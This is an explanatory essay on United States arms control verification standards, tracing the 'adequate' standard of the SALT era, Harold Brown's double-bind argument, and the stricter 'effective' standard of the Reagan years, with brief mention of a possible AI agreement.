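# Adequate and Effective Verification: United States Arms Control Standards and What They Imply for an AI Agreement

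## What verification is and why a standard is needed

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. The parties are usually rivals, and each wants assurance that the other is complying. Verification is the judgement a state makes about the other's compliance, based on satellite photographs, intercepted signals, inspectors' reports and other evidence. That evidence is never complete, so United States governments have had to tell the Senate, whose consent a treaty needs, how much assurance is enough.

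Since the 1970s, United States officials have used two terms for the verification they require. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, they promised "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States would detect, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to pose a significant military risk. The Reagan administration adopted "effective" verification in the 1980s and presented it as the stricter test. Do the two terms name different standards? And which would suit an agreement on artificial intelligence, where inspectors might have to count computer chips instead of missiles? Diplomacy on AI has not yet gone far enough to test an answer. President Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping of China agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026),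 but the summit ended without plans even for nuclear arms control talks.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing, and verification is the judgement that follows. *Verification* (Krass 1985), the opening chapter of a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the stages from one to the other. A sensor records something, such as a missile's exhaust plume, and technicians turn the recording into figures for temperature, speed and altitude. Analysts then try to identify the event from these figures, usually with help from other sources and occasionally by asking the other party for an explanation. Finally, officials decide how much a possible violation matters to national security. Krass observes that people agree fairly easily on what the evidence is, but much less easily on what it means. *Monitoring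 and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a study for the US Congress, calls this evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

The recent case of New START shows that a verification judgement can go well beyond the monitoring data. The 2010 treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Russia had refused inspections since 2022 and stopped sending treaty data in 2023, so for 2024 the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. However, officials could not certify that Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads all year, and thought it might have exceeded that number slightly for part of the time. They also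 declined to conclude that Russia's noncompliance threatened US national security. Better monitoring could have made the warhead finding more precise, but officials would still have had to judge whether the noncompliance threatened national security.

### How states monitor one another

National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites, radars and signal receivers, which it uses without entering the other's territory. For example, analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs. Woolf points out that states would run these systems with or without a treaty because they supply basic military intelligence, but a treaty can protect them. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, whose text appears in Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, each party agreed not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment against them.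 The same clause exempted existing construction and assembly practices, so a state that already did such work under a roof could continue.

On-site inspectors can check details that satellite images of a missile base don't show, such as how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Under New START, the host country had to declare the number of reentry vehicles (the casings that carry warheads) on each deployed missile at the inspected base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles themselves.

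Cooperative measures are steps a party takes to make itself easier to monitor. Late in the SALT II talks, the Soviet delegation handed over official figures for Soviet bombers and launchers, which it had always refused to do. The delegation's head, Vladimir Semyonov, told the Americans that he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history". Such figures prove nothing on their own, since a party that cheats can declare false ones, but they give the other side a specific claim to test.

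Diplomats usually call satellites "non-intrusive" and inspectors "intrusive", a usage Krass finds strange. By the same logic, tapping a householder's telephone and questioning his visitors would not be intrusive as long as nobody entered his property. The distinction still mattered in negotiations. Monitoring for a treaty and spying for a war plan use the same instruments, so one agency can aim missiles with the photographs another used to confirm compliance. Soviet negotiators held that inspection without disarmament was espionage, and American negotiators replied that a promise to disarm was empty without inspection.

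### Why some doubt always remains

A photograph can show that a missile is at a base, but to show that there are no others anywhere, a state would have to search every building, tunnel and forest at once, including places its rival chose because they were hard to see. So no treaty is "100% verifiable", in Woolf's phrase.

Inspections reduce uncertainty about compliance but do not eliminate it. New START let the United States check the warheads on up to ten Russian missiles a year. Suppose a state has 400 missiles and inspectors choose ten at random. If four missiles carry undeclared extra warheads, the chance of finding at least one of them is about one in ten; if 80 do, the chance is about nine in ten. The real odds differed because satellites, notifications and twice-yearly declarations added evidence, and because a government considering a violation had to weigh the consequences of being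 caught even once. Still, a system that would very probably detect large violations can miss small ones. The U.S. State Department acknowledged that full inspections and data for 2024 would have been uniquely valuable but would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number of Russian warheads.

Closer monitoring also produces more false alarms. SALT II forbade either side to change the throw-weight of an existing long-range missile, roughly the load it can carry, by more than 5 per cent. Krass supposes that the available techniques could establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. A government that made accusations on such evidence would risk accusing an innocent party, but if it waited for certainty, the new missile might already be in service. Raising the threshold for suspicion reduces false alarms but lets more real violations go undetected.

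A government will tolerate more doubt about compliance when it thinks less is at stake. The United States joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention although its own arms control agency regarded the ban as difficult to verify. The agency's reasoning, which Krass quotes in the SIPRI chapter *The politics of verification*, was that these weapons were of doubtful use and that a rival who kept some would not shift the military balance. By the mid-1980s, after reports of violations, Vice President George Bush was complaining that the convention lacked effective verification, although its text had not changed. Tolerance also depends on whether a government thinks the other side has a motive to cheat. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited US and Russian warheads, had no verification provisions, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld defended this to the Senate by arguing that neither side had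 any interest in evading the treaty.

Each of these governments accepted some risk of undetected cheating and gave a reason specific to the treaty it was considering. A standard is an attempt to state in general terms how much risk is acceptable, before anyone has to judge a particular treaty or an ambiguous photograph.

### The agreements

Six agreements between Washington and Moscow make up most of the American record. The earlier ones relied on national technical means. The 1987 treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) was the first of the six to allow inspectors onto the other side's territory, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) extended the practice.

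None of the six is in force today. SALT II never entered into force, although both governments kept to its main limits until 1986, according to the reference article *SALT Treaties*. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022). New START expired in February 2026. Russia's foreign minister promised to respect its central limits for as long as the United States did, while President Trump called for a new and better treaty, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

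| Agreement and year of signature | What it limited | How each side checked the other | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | A freeze on launchers for long-range land-based and submarine missiles | National technical means, with a ban on interference and deliberate concealment | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range ballistic missiles | As for the Interim Agreement | US withdrew in 2002 |
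| SALT II (1979) | Long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, at first 2,400 a side | National technical means; limits on encrypting missile-test signals; a simple exchange of weapon numbers | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty (1987) | A ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means; detailed data exchanges; on-site inspection; a continuous watch outside one missile plant in each country | US withdrew in August 2019 |
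| START (1991) | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers a side, under the treaty's counting rules | The INF methods, with more kinds of inspection and an exchange of missile-test recordings | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | National technical means; twice-yearly data; notifications; short-notice inspections | Expired in February 2026, with no successor |

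### Why verification became an American issue

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate approved New START in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than the treaty needed.

Soviet leaders distrusted Washington at least as much as Washington distrusted them, and they had their own worries about verification. In the SALT II talks, they worried about cruise missiles because satellites cannot tell a nuclear-armed one from a conventional one. At one point they reportedly offered a limited ban on encrypting missile-test signals in return for a total ban on cruise missiles. Cold War specialists nevertheless used to say that verification was, for practical purposes, an American concern, and Krass asks in what sense this was true.

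Krass attributes this to two differences between the countries. The first was that American military plans came out in budget documents, congressional hearings, trade journals and leaks, while open Soviet sources revealed almost nothing. Krass thinks people exaggerated this difficulty, and cites William Colby, a former CIA director, who held that US intelligence had learned over thirty years to penetrate Soviet secrecy about weapons. The second difference, which mattered more, was the distribution of power. In Moscow, only a few people near the top needed reassurance, and they were politically similar and could agree among themselves to take a risk. In Washington, the doubters had access to the press and friends in the intelligence agencies, and a minority of the Senate could block a treaty.

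The account of Moscow is weaker than the American one, since quarrels inside the Soviet government seldom became known to outsiders, and Krass admits that the evidence on them is fragmentary. Public records support the American account. The United States had lost its listening posts in Iran, and the Soviet Union was encrypting signals from its missile tests. Senators Henry Jackson, John Glenn and Howard Baker argued in the SALT II hearings that these two developments together would make crucial provisions of the treaty unverifiable. The negotiators had kept Jackson's views in mind through both rounds of SALT.

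A president could try to avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule by submitting an agreement instead of a treaty, since an agreement required only simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Richard Nixon did this with the SALT I Interim Agreement. Jimmy Carter kept the option open for SALT II until late in the talks, then committed to a treaty because he worried that anything else would look like an evasion of the Senate.

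Verification also gave people who disliked an agreement for other reasons a respectable objection to it. In a compilation of negotiating proposals that Krass draws on, 20 of 22 American proposals included intrusive monitoring, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones. This suggests a real difference in outlook, but both governments made some of these offers expecting a refusal, and Krass does not claim to know how many. The United States fairly clearly planned one such offer during SALT I. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that Nixon had told the delegation to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept this condition.

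## The case for adequate verification in the SALT years

The idea behind adequate verification predates the SALT talks. In *Letter From President Nixon* (July 1969), Nixon told Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and head of the American delegation, that he would accept limits on American forces only if the United States could detect Soviet violations "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He conceded that complete assurance might be impossible, but the margin of uncertainty had to be reasonable, and he added, "I will make this judgement." He also wanted evidence of both Soviet compliance and violations that he could show the public, because he hoped to spare himself and later presidents divisive disputes on the subject.

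Nixon did not use the word "adequate" in this letter. Krass writes in the SIPRI chapter that Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his charge to the delegation, so the phrase may come from a later instruction. Smith was already using the word. In a letter he left with Nixon the same day, he suggested suspending tests of multiple-warhead missiles, with both sides free to resume them if a permanent ban could not be "verified adequately".

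Robert Perry of the Rand Corporation, in *The Faces of Verification* (1977), traces the idea to 1965, when some American specialists concluded that the United States could adequately verify limits on missile launchers without sending inspectors. Washington had insisted on inspectors since 1946, and Moscow had usually refused them. In 1967 Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official who later led the SALT II delegation, publicly suggested that the United States rely on its "own unilateral capability". Official policy called for inspectors until 1970, when the Soviet Union ruled them out. "Adequate" therefore came to describe what Americans could learn without entering Soviet territory, and a critic could fairly ask whether officials had chosen the standard to suit the means they had.

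In 1977, Congress amended the act that had created Smith's agency to require "adequate verification" of any arms control agreement, along with reports to Congress on the subject. According to Krass, the House had suggested "effective", the word the Reagan administration later adopted, but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it was less ambiguous.

### The working definition

The full definition used under Nixon, Ford and Carter required American intelligence to detect any Soviet cheating that posed a "significant military risk" or affected the strategic balance, "in time for the United States to respond effectively". Each part of this definition (risk, detection, time and response) requires some judgment.

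The reference to risk excludes violations that have no military effect. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman defended this exclusion in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for mock Senate hearings in Ohio. They argued that verification existed to protect the treaty's benefits rather than to win legal points. But people disagreed about which military advantages mattered. Smith held that nuclear weapons served mainly to deter the other side from using its own, and on that view a country that can always retaliate can tolerate a fairly large shift in numbers. Perry thought an imbalance could also be used for coercion, which would make smaller violations significant.

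Intelligence agencies were responsible for detecting violations and did not have to prove them as a prosecutor would. Milburn and Watman thought that a suspicion well short of proof justified asking Moscow for an explanation, and that the reply would itself be evidence. How much time the United States had depended on how long the violator needed. Milburn and Watman estimated that a major weapons programme took about ten years from research to deployment, so the United States could miss the early years and still have some warning.

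An effective response was harder to guarantee. In February 1978 the arms control agency assessed the draft SALT II treaty in a paper printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). The agency counted American industry and weapons research as a hedge, because the United States could expand its own programmes if it caught the Soviet Union cheating. Perry doubted that a democracy would quickly pay for an arms build-up on ambiguous evidence. A president might also have to choose between exposing a violation and protecting the intelligence source that had revealed it.

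In 1976 the agency had published four factors for deciding when verification is adequate:

- how friendly or hostile the parties are;
- how much risk a violation would pose;
- how easy or difficult it would be to respond;
- what political benefits the treaty offers.

The working definition already includes risk and response. Adding hostility and political benefit means that the same monitoring could be adequate for one treaty and inadequate for another. Krass finds the list too general to guide policy. It implies that a treaty limiting a hostile state's important weapons needs a lot of verification and that a symbolic treaty among friends needs little, but officials presumably knew that already.

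Comparing benefits with verification problems was more useful for single provisions. The agency's 1978 assessment gave cruise missiles as the prime example. The United States wanted certain options for these weapons and could get them only by allowing the Soviet Union the same options, which made Soviet compliance harder to check. Whether verification was adequate depended partly on how much the United States wanted the provision.

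### Harold Brown's double bind

Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defence, gave the best-known argument for the standard when he testified to the Senate on SALT II in 1979. He said that a "double bind" deterred the Soviet Union from cheating. Any cheating small enough to escape detection would have no military significance, so it would hardly be worth the political risk. If the Soviet Union cheated enough to affect the military balance, the United States would detect it in time to respond as the situation required.

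This holds only if the United States can detect every violation large enough to matter. Suppose American intelligence could reliably detect a secret deployment only if it had at least 50 missiles, and the Soviet Union needed 100 to change the balance. The United States would then detect any violation well before it changed the balance. But if 30 missiles were enough, the Soviet Union could deploy 40 and have a good chance of gaining an advantage without being detected.

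The arms control agency had made much the same case in its 1978 assessment, which also considered whether the Soviet Union could cheat a little on several provisions at once. The agency argued that each additional violation gave analysts another chance to detect cheating. If five small violations each had a 40 per cent chance of detection, and the chances were independent, all five would escape detection only about 8 per cent of the time. The agency added that although a chance of detection slightly below 50 per cent counted as "low confidence" for the United States, a Soviet planner would probably see it as high risk. Krass describes a similar disagreement among specialists on nuclear test bans, some of whom would demand a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret test, while others thought a 30 per cent chance would deter one.

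Milburn and Watman applied the same arithmetic to a new weapon. It would have to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had at least a fair ability to observe every stage except research. Even if the chance of detection were only one half at each of the other four stages, the weapon would go undetected through all four about 6 per cent of the time. This calculation also assumes that the chances are independent, which they may not be, because a government that can hide a factory is probably better than average at hiding what the factory produces.

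Deterrence also depended on what Soviet leaders believed about American monitoring. Perry wrote in 1977 that they would not seriously try to cheat as long as they thought the United States could detect it. He warned that even modest doubts about American satellites, or about the limits of Soviet deception, could bring down the whole structure.

Brown's argument tacitly assumes that both arsenals were so large, and so nearly equal, that only a large change would matter. A hundred secret missiles would have added about 4 per cent to SALT II's initial limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers, but 20 per cent to a limit of 500, so his case would have been harder to make at the lower limit. Senator John Glenn, who cared more about verification than about the treaty's ceilings, told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance in 1977 that the numbers were so high as to be virtually meaningless. He wished the two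 countries were arguing about 500 or 550 instead, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript.

Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, had concluded in 1961 that inspection must increase as arsenals shrink. Mark Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a study for Congress, applied the point to Reagan's plan for deep cuts, arguing that with smaller forces on both sides, a cheater would need fewer hidden weapons to upset the balance. Krass objects that Wiesner assumed a constant level of distrust. Rivals who had disarmed that far would probably trust each other more, and American demands for verification had grown since 1961 even as arsenals grew. He may be right about the politics, but some distrust would presumably remain, and a hidden missile is still worth more to a cheater when the other side has fewer.

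### Monitoring SALT II

The negotiators shaped the SALT agreements around what each side could monitor. They limited launchers (missile silos and submarine tubes) because satellites could count them. Missiles can be stored out of sight, and Lowenthal notes that an outsider cannot tell what a factory is making without seeing the product leave or having someone inside.

Satellites could not count warheads either, so the negotiators relied on flight tests. American radars could track a test missile releasing its warheads, and the United States argued that every missile of that type should count as carrying the largest number observed. The parties agreed on ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18. Some Soviet missiles existed in both single-warhead and multiple-warhead versions, and the parties agreed to count both versions as multiple-warhead missiles. Americans called this rule "once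 MIRVed, all MIRVed", after the abbreviation for multiple warheads with separate targets.

High limits made such rough counting tolerable. The American Minuteman III missile had flown with seven warheads in tests, although the deployed ones reportedly carried no more than three. This difference mattered little while the treaty limited launchers, but Reagan's 1982 proposal would have capped land-based warheads at 2,500. By Lowenthal's figures, a strict counting rule would have counted 3,850 warheads on the 550 Minuteman IIIs instead of 1,650, which alone would have exceeded the limit.

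Bennett and Kupperman (1979) disagreed in *The Battle Over Verification* about whether counting launchers was enough. Paul Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the Soviet Union had virtually no chance of building extra silos or submarines unnoticed. Charles Kupperman, of the Committee on the Present Danger, replied that SALT II did not limit the number of missiles in storage, and that a satellite could not see inside a shed. Extra missiles would matter most if crews could reload silos quickly, which seemed possible for two Soviet missile types that left the silo before their engines fired. The negotiators banned rapid-reload launchers and the storage of surplus missiles at launch sites. The United States could look for such stores by satellite, but its intelligence agencies still disagreed about how fast the Soviet Union could reload.

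The standard applied to American weapons too. The United States was planning a mobile missile, the MX, which would move around a "racetrack" on federal land in the West. *Getting Ready for SALT*, an unsigned draft speech, promised that the United States would not deploy any mobile system that prevented adequate verification of the number of launchers, and would hold Soviet systems to the same rule.

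### How confident officials were

Officials graded their confidence in verifying a treaty as high, high-moderate, moderate, low or very low, a scale that Lowenthal takes from Brown's testimony. In its 1978 assessment, the arms control agency divided verification into three tasks: counting launchers and bombers, measuring quantities such as the weight a missile could carry, and watching for banned activities. It acknowledged that cheating might go undetected in some areas, but judged the agreement as a whole adequately verifiable. Vance had told the senators a few months earlier that a treaty with some unverifiable elements might be better than no treaty.

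Glenn was not satisfied and told Vance that the Soviet Union could test a missile that released four or five warheads while its carrier had room for 50 or 75. American sensors would record a test within the limits and miss the extra capacity. Vance answered that no government would risk relying on a system it had never fully tested. Glenn still thought it was a big problem. Vance's reply is reasonable for a government planning a first strike, where everything has to work, but weaker for one that only wants the option of adding warheads later.

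The two listening posts that the United States lost in Iran had followed Soviet missile tests at low altitude. In an April 1979 statement carried by the New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), Brown estimated that regaining the full capability would take until 1983 or 1984, but that regaining enough to verify SALT II adequately would take about a year. He was distinguishing what the United States wanted to know about Soviet missiles from what it needed to know for the treaty. Each new Soviet missile would need about 20 test flights over several years, and analysts would judge it from the whole series, so they did not need to observe every flight. Senator Jake Garn called verification without the Iranian posts impossible.

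Brown had a good answer to the fear that a new missile might go unnoticed, but his answer on measurement was weaker. If the remaining stations missed the same early part of every flight, 20 tests would leave the same gap as one. Kupperman thought the United States could no longer verify the power of Soviet boosters, the performance of their engines or the weight they could lift. Bennett replied that radar in the Aleutian Islands tracked the descending warheads and let analysts calculate that weight. He also proposed better equipment in Turkey and flights by U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. Kupperman pointed out that Turkey would not open its airspace to the U-2s without Soviet permission.

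Soviet encryption threatened the same measurements. A test missile radios data on its performance to its engineers, and American analysts intercepted these signals to estimate how much the missile could carry. SALT II banned encryption only when it impeded verification, so the parties still had to agree on which signals were needed for verification. American officials denied that past encryption had impeded verification, but there was no guarantee that future encryption would not do so.

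If the Americans thought the Soviet Union had broken the rule, they could take the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, said this privacy made the exchanges candid. However, the commission negotiated over complaints and did not issue verdicts. Making a complaint might also reveal to the Soviet Union which signals the Americans could read and found useful.

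After the loss of the Iranian posts and the encryption, the United States could still count silos and submarines almost as well as before, and Brown's double bind was strongest for those counts. But it became easier to improve a missile beyond the treaty's limits without the United States noticing in time. Senators with access to secret information had trouble judging how much this mattered. According to the press report *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, an observer said that the Senate Intelligence Committee's findings could be taken either way, and Glenn had read them without reaching a conclusion.

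### A thousand secret weapons a year

A proposed ban on producing fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, shows how much cheating an adequate system might miss. Early in Nixon's presidency, his officials considered how to verify such a ban. A memorandum to the president, described in *Page 5 from Nixon. NSSM 20-23. Box H-136* (2023), proposed that the United States stop demanding inspections of suspected secret plants and rely on international inspectors at declared plants and on its own intelligence for the rest.

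In 1984 Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi, at Princeton, suggested calling a ban of this kind adequately verifiable if there was a reasonable probability of detecting secret production or diversion that exceeded 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. Krass calculates that this averages 1 per cent a year, equal to 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or 1 tonne of weapon-grade plutonium. The threshold looks cautious in military terms, since it is hard to imagine 1 per cent a year upsetting the balance between two such large stockpiles. But that 1 per cent was enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons, so over the decade a violator could make material for 10,000 without reliable detection.

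To have 10,000 usable weapons, the violator would still have to build the warheads, provide missiles or aircraft to carry them and work them into its military plans, all in secret. Violations below the threshold would also be risky, since inspectors or spies might discover them. Krass expected these qualifications to get lost in public debate.

Brown saw the same difficulty, saying of the proposal, "For an American president, the political problem is the real one." If opponents accused a president of considering verification adequate when it allowed that many secret Soviet bombs a year, the accusation "would quite likely make the front page of the New York Times". In his double bind argument, Brown had assumed that violations too small to affect the military balance would not matter much, but here he accepted that they could matter a great deal to the president who had to defend the treaty.

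The word "adequate" made the standard harder to defend. During the SALT II hearings a senator told Brown that his repeated use of "adequately" was bothersome, and guessed that Mrs Brown would be a little suspicious if he came home and said he had been "adequately faithful" to her. Brown replied that in both cases "it would depend upon the alternative offered".

Krass points out that the senator had compared a standard of behaviour with a standard for monitoring it. SALT II required the Soviet Union to comply fully, and "adequate" described only how well the United States could check compliance. Brown answered that without the treaty, American intelligence would face many of the same uncertainties, with no restrictions on encryption and probably more missiles to watch. This is a good reason to prefer SALT II to no treaty. It does not establish that the verification was adequate, because a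 treaty can leave a country better off and still allow a dangerous violation to go undetected.

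## The case for a stricter standard and "trust but verify"

Harold Brown had argued that small violations of SALT II would not matter because both arsenals were so large. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I and became a leading opponent of SALT II, objected to this kind of reasoning in the 1979 Senate hearings. In a passage that Krass quotes in the SIPRI chapter, he argued that if nothing beyond a minimum deterrent counted as significant, then none of the treaty's limits were "strategically significant" either. A Soviet violation of any limit that protected the United States would therefore matter, and a treaty without such limits was hardly worth signing.

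Brown's side could reply that a ceiling of 2,400 launchers may be worth having because it stops a rival from building 4,000, even if few people would worry about 2,450. But anyone who argues this has to say where between 2,450 and 4,000 the danger begins, and Americans had never agreed on that.

### Three schools

Krass, following the analyst G. C. Buchan, divides American opinion on verification into substantive, legalistic and metaphysical schools. Brown and Gerard Smith belonged to the substantive school, which cared only about cheating large enough to have military effects. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of several violations in January 1984, Smith replied that they had no substantial military significance and had not changed the balance of power. This view requires fairly little of satellites and analysts.

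Members of the legalistic school thought every breach mattered. They treated compliance as a measure of the other side's good faith, and they believed a government that let small breaches pass would lose credibility when it objected to a large one. A rival might even commit a small breach to see how the government would respond.

The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) applied this reasoning to SALT I. The agreement let the Soviet Union put more missiles on submarines only if it dismantled older launchers. By 1976 it had fallen behind on dismantling 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted the delay before the Americans could complain, and agreed to send no more missile submarines on sea trials until they had caught up. The US government later reported some minor procedural discrepancies but concluded that nobody could use the old launchers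 or quickly reactivate them. A member of the substantive school would have considered the matter settled. The Heritage Foundation saw the discrepancies as a sign that Moscow would take "incremental advantage" of any relaxation in American surveillance. The evidence fits that reading, but it also fits an ordinary construction delay, and the Soviet admission makes a deliberate test of American resolve less likely.

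The critics had a stronger example in the dispute over the SS-19 missile. SALT I prohibited converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the parties never agreed on what "heavy" meant. They agreed only not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. A silo that is 15 per cent wider has about a third more volume, and one that is 15 per cent wider and deeper has about half as much again. The United States unilaterally announced that it would regard as heavy any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres. The Soviet Union never accepted this definition and replaced a light missile with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres. American monitoring had worked well, since analysts knew the missile's size, but the deployment broke no agreed rule. Stricter enforcement would not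 have helped, because the treaty did not define a heavy missile.

Krass has two objections to the legalistic view. First, analysts who must report every small discrepancy will raise more false alarms. Second, people who compare a treaty to a contract seldom apply the comparison consistently. An American court presumes that a party has kept a contract until someone proves otherwise, but the legalists often presumed that Moscow would cheat, so they could easily treat their own suspicion as proof.

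### What nobody has found

Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist, gave the metaphysical school its motto: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Katz called it a theorem. Krass replies that it is a tautology, because anything successfully hidden has by definition not been found. No evidence could count against it, and Krass thinks people repeated it only to keep suspicion alive.

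Krass is right about the logic, but the joke has a sound point behind it, which is that a list of the violations American intelligence has caught does not show what share it catches. Ten discoveries could be all of the violations or a tenth of them. Katz also argued that the United States had counted Soviet missiles successfully because the Soviet Union had not tried very hard to hide them, so nobody knew how well American satellites would perform if it tried harder. Confidence based on past success might therefore be too high.

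Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, imagines that the United States estimates the Soviet force of SS-20 missile launchers at 440, and that the Soviet Union accepts this figure but really has 800. The two sides then agree to cut the force by half. Dewey says that Moscow would keep 400 launchers instead of the 220 the West expected, but if it destroyed only the agreed 220, it would keep 580. Inspectors could confirm the destruction of all 220 launchers and the treaty would still have failed. Dewey also reports that the United States did not know whether the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten warheads or fourteen or more. The Soviet Union had about 300 of these missiles, so four extra warheads on each would add about 1,200 warheads.

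These are good reasons for wanting better monitoring, but the metaphysical school also wanted the Soviet Union to prove that it was not cheating. No monitoring system can supply that proof, because nobody can look everywhere at once. Krass compares the demand with Othello's, which Desdemona could not meet because she had no way to prove that she had never been unfaithful. He puts the senator who asked Brown about being "adequately faithful" in this school.

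Random inspection doesn't remove the problem. Krass describes a scheme in which a state moves a permitted number of missiles among a much larger number of shelters and opens a random selection of the shelters to the other side's satellites. Suppose there are 1,000 shelters and the treaty allows 100 missiles. Opening 50 shelters would reveal about five missiles on average if the state is honest, and about six if it has secretly deployed 120. Either count is unremarkable in both cases, so an observer who expects honesty and one who expects cheating can both take the result as confirmation. Opening more shelters would reduce the uncertainty, but only opening all of them at once would establish how many missiles they hold, and there might still be missiles elsewhere.

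At the extreme, people treat even reassuring evidence as alarming. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Maxwell Taylor and John F. Kennedy took the lack of evidence for a large Soviet deployment as a sign that one was about to happen. A person who reasons like this cannot tell a good monitoring system from a bad one, because neither will satisfy him. The defensible part of Katz's case is much narrower. A government should ask how large a violation could be before it would probably be detected, and should not answer by pointing to the violations it has already caught.

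### What changed after 1981

The critics had organised before they took office. Nitze and Eugene Rostow helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which went public on 11 November 1976, nine days after the presidential election. By the end of 1979, according to Everard's *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, its leaders had taken part in 479 broadcasts, press conferences, debates and speeches, and had distributed more than 200,000 pamphlets and reports. Reagan, who was a member, gave many of the committee's directors posts in his administration after he won the 1980 election, and Rostow became head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Krass observes that under earlier presidents the agency and the State Department had usually been more willing than the Pentagon to accept imperfect verification. The new officials agreed with one another more and, he thought, were less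 flexible. He placed their policy somewhere between the legalistic and the metaphysical.

In July 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that unverifiable agreements "only increase uncertainty, tensions, and risks", in a passage quoted at the start of *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer, 1984). He blamed the modest results of the 1970s on Soviet unwillingness to accept stronger verification. That October, in *United States Objectives in Arms Control Negotiations with the Soviet Union*, a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations, Rostow (1981) said that the United States was at or near the limit of what it could verify by national technical means alone. The administration had told Moscow that future agreements would also need cooperative measures and had invited it to discuss them in any way it preferred. It had received no answer. Rostow also wanted "a radical improvement"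 in the supply of Soviet data. The Soviet Union had provided basic totals late in the SALT II talks, but the Americans had otherwise had to negotiate from their own estimates.

Krass quotes two principles that Rostow laid down for the new policy. The first was that the United States would now decide which limits were strategically significant and then work out the measures needed to verify them, instead of negotiating only about things its satellites could see. The second was that verification should make ambiguous situations less likely, as well as detect real threats in time.

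Colonel Richard Shearer of the US Air Force, writing at the National Defense University, gives the best argument for choosing the limits first. He accepts that the SALT agreements were adequately verifiable, but says this was because the negotiators left out almost everything that was hard to verify. They counted launchers as a stand-in for warheads, so each side could put more warheads on each missile without breaking the agreement, and both did. The American submarine-launched Poseidon carried nine or ten warheads, and the planned MX would carry ten.

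According to Shearer, this made both countries less safe. An attacker who uses two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten comes out eight ahead, but one who uses two against a missile carrying one ends up one behind. Missiles with many warheads therefore give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and the launcher limits encouraged both countries to build them. A limit on warheads would have removed much of that incentive, but verifying it would probably have required inspectors. Shearer may blame the counting rules too much, because the United States wanted multiple warheads for its own reasons, and Nixon had apparently been ready to use a demand for inspection to prevent a ban. Still, a government that limits only what it can easily count may end up limiting the wrong things, however well it verifies the treaty.

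Krass finds Rostow's first principle essentially the same as the Soviet position, apart from its emphasis. Soviet diplomats had long held that the parties should settle what to limit before they discussed how to check it. In the late 1950s Ambassador Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. In practice the two positions differed, because Rostow did not intend to sign anything until the verification was in place.

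His principle on ambiguity is newer and harder to apply. The SS-19 affair shows why he wanted it. A doubtful case does political damage even if the parties eventually resolve it. Reagan's officials suggested that negotiators write simpler agreements, or that the Soviet Union accept more cooperative measures, which would also be a "litmus test" of whether it was serious. Krass answers that a rule against ambiguity would exclude some of the most valuable agreements, such as a ban on chemical weapons or on all nuclear tests. And since no treaty is free of ambiguity, officials would still have to decide how much to tolerate, which leads Krass to ask, half jokingly, when verification becomes "adequately effective".

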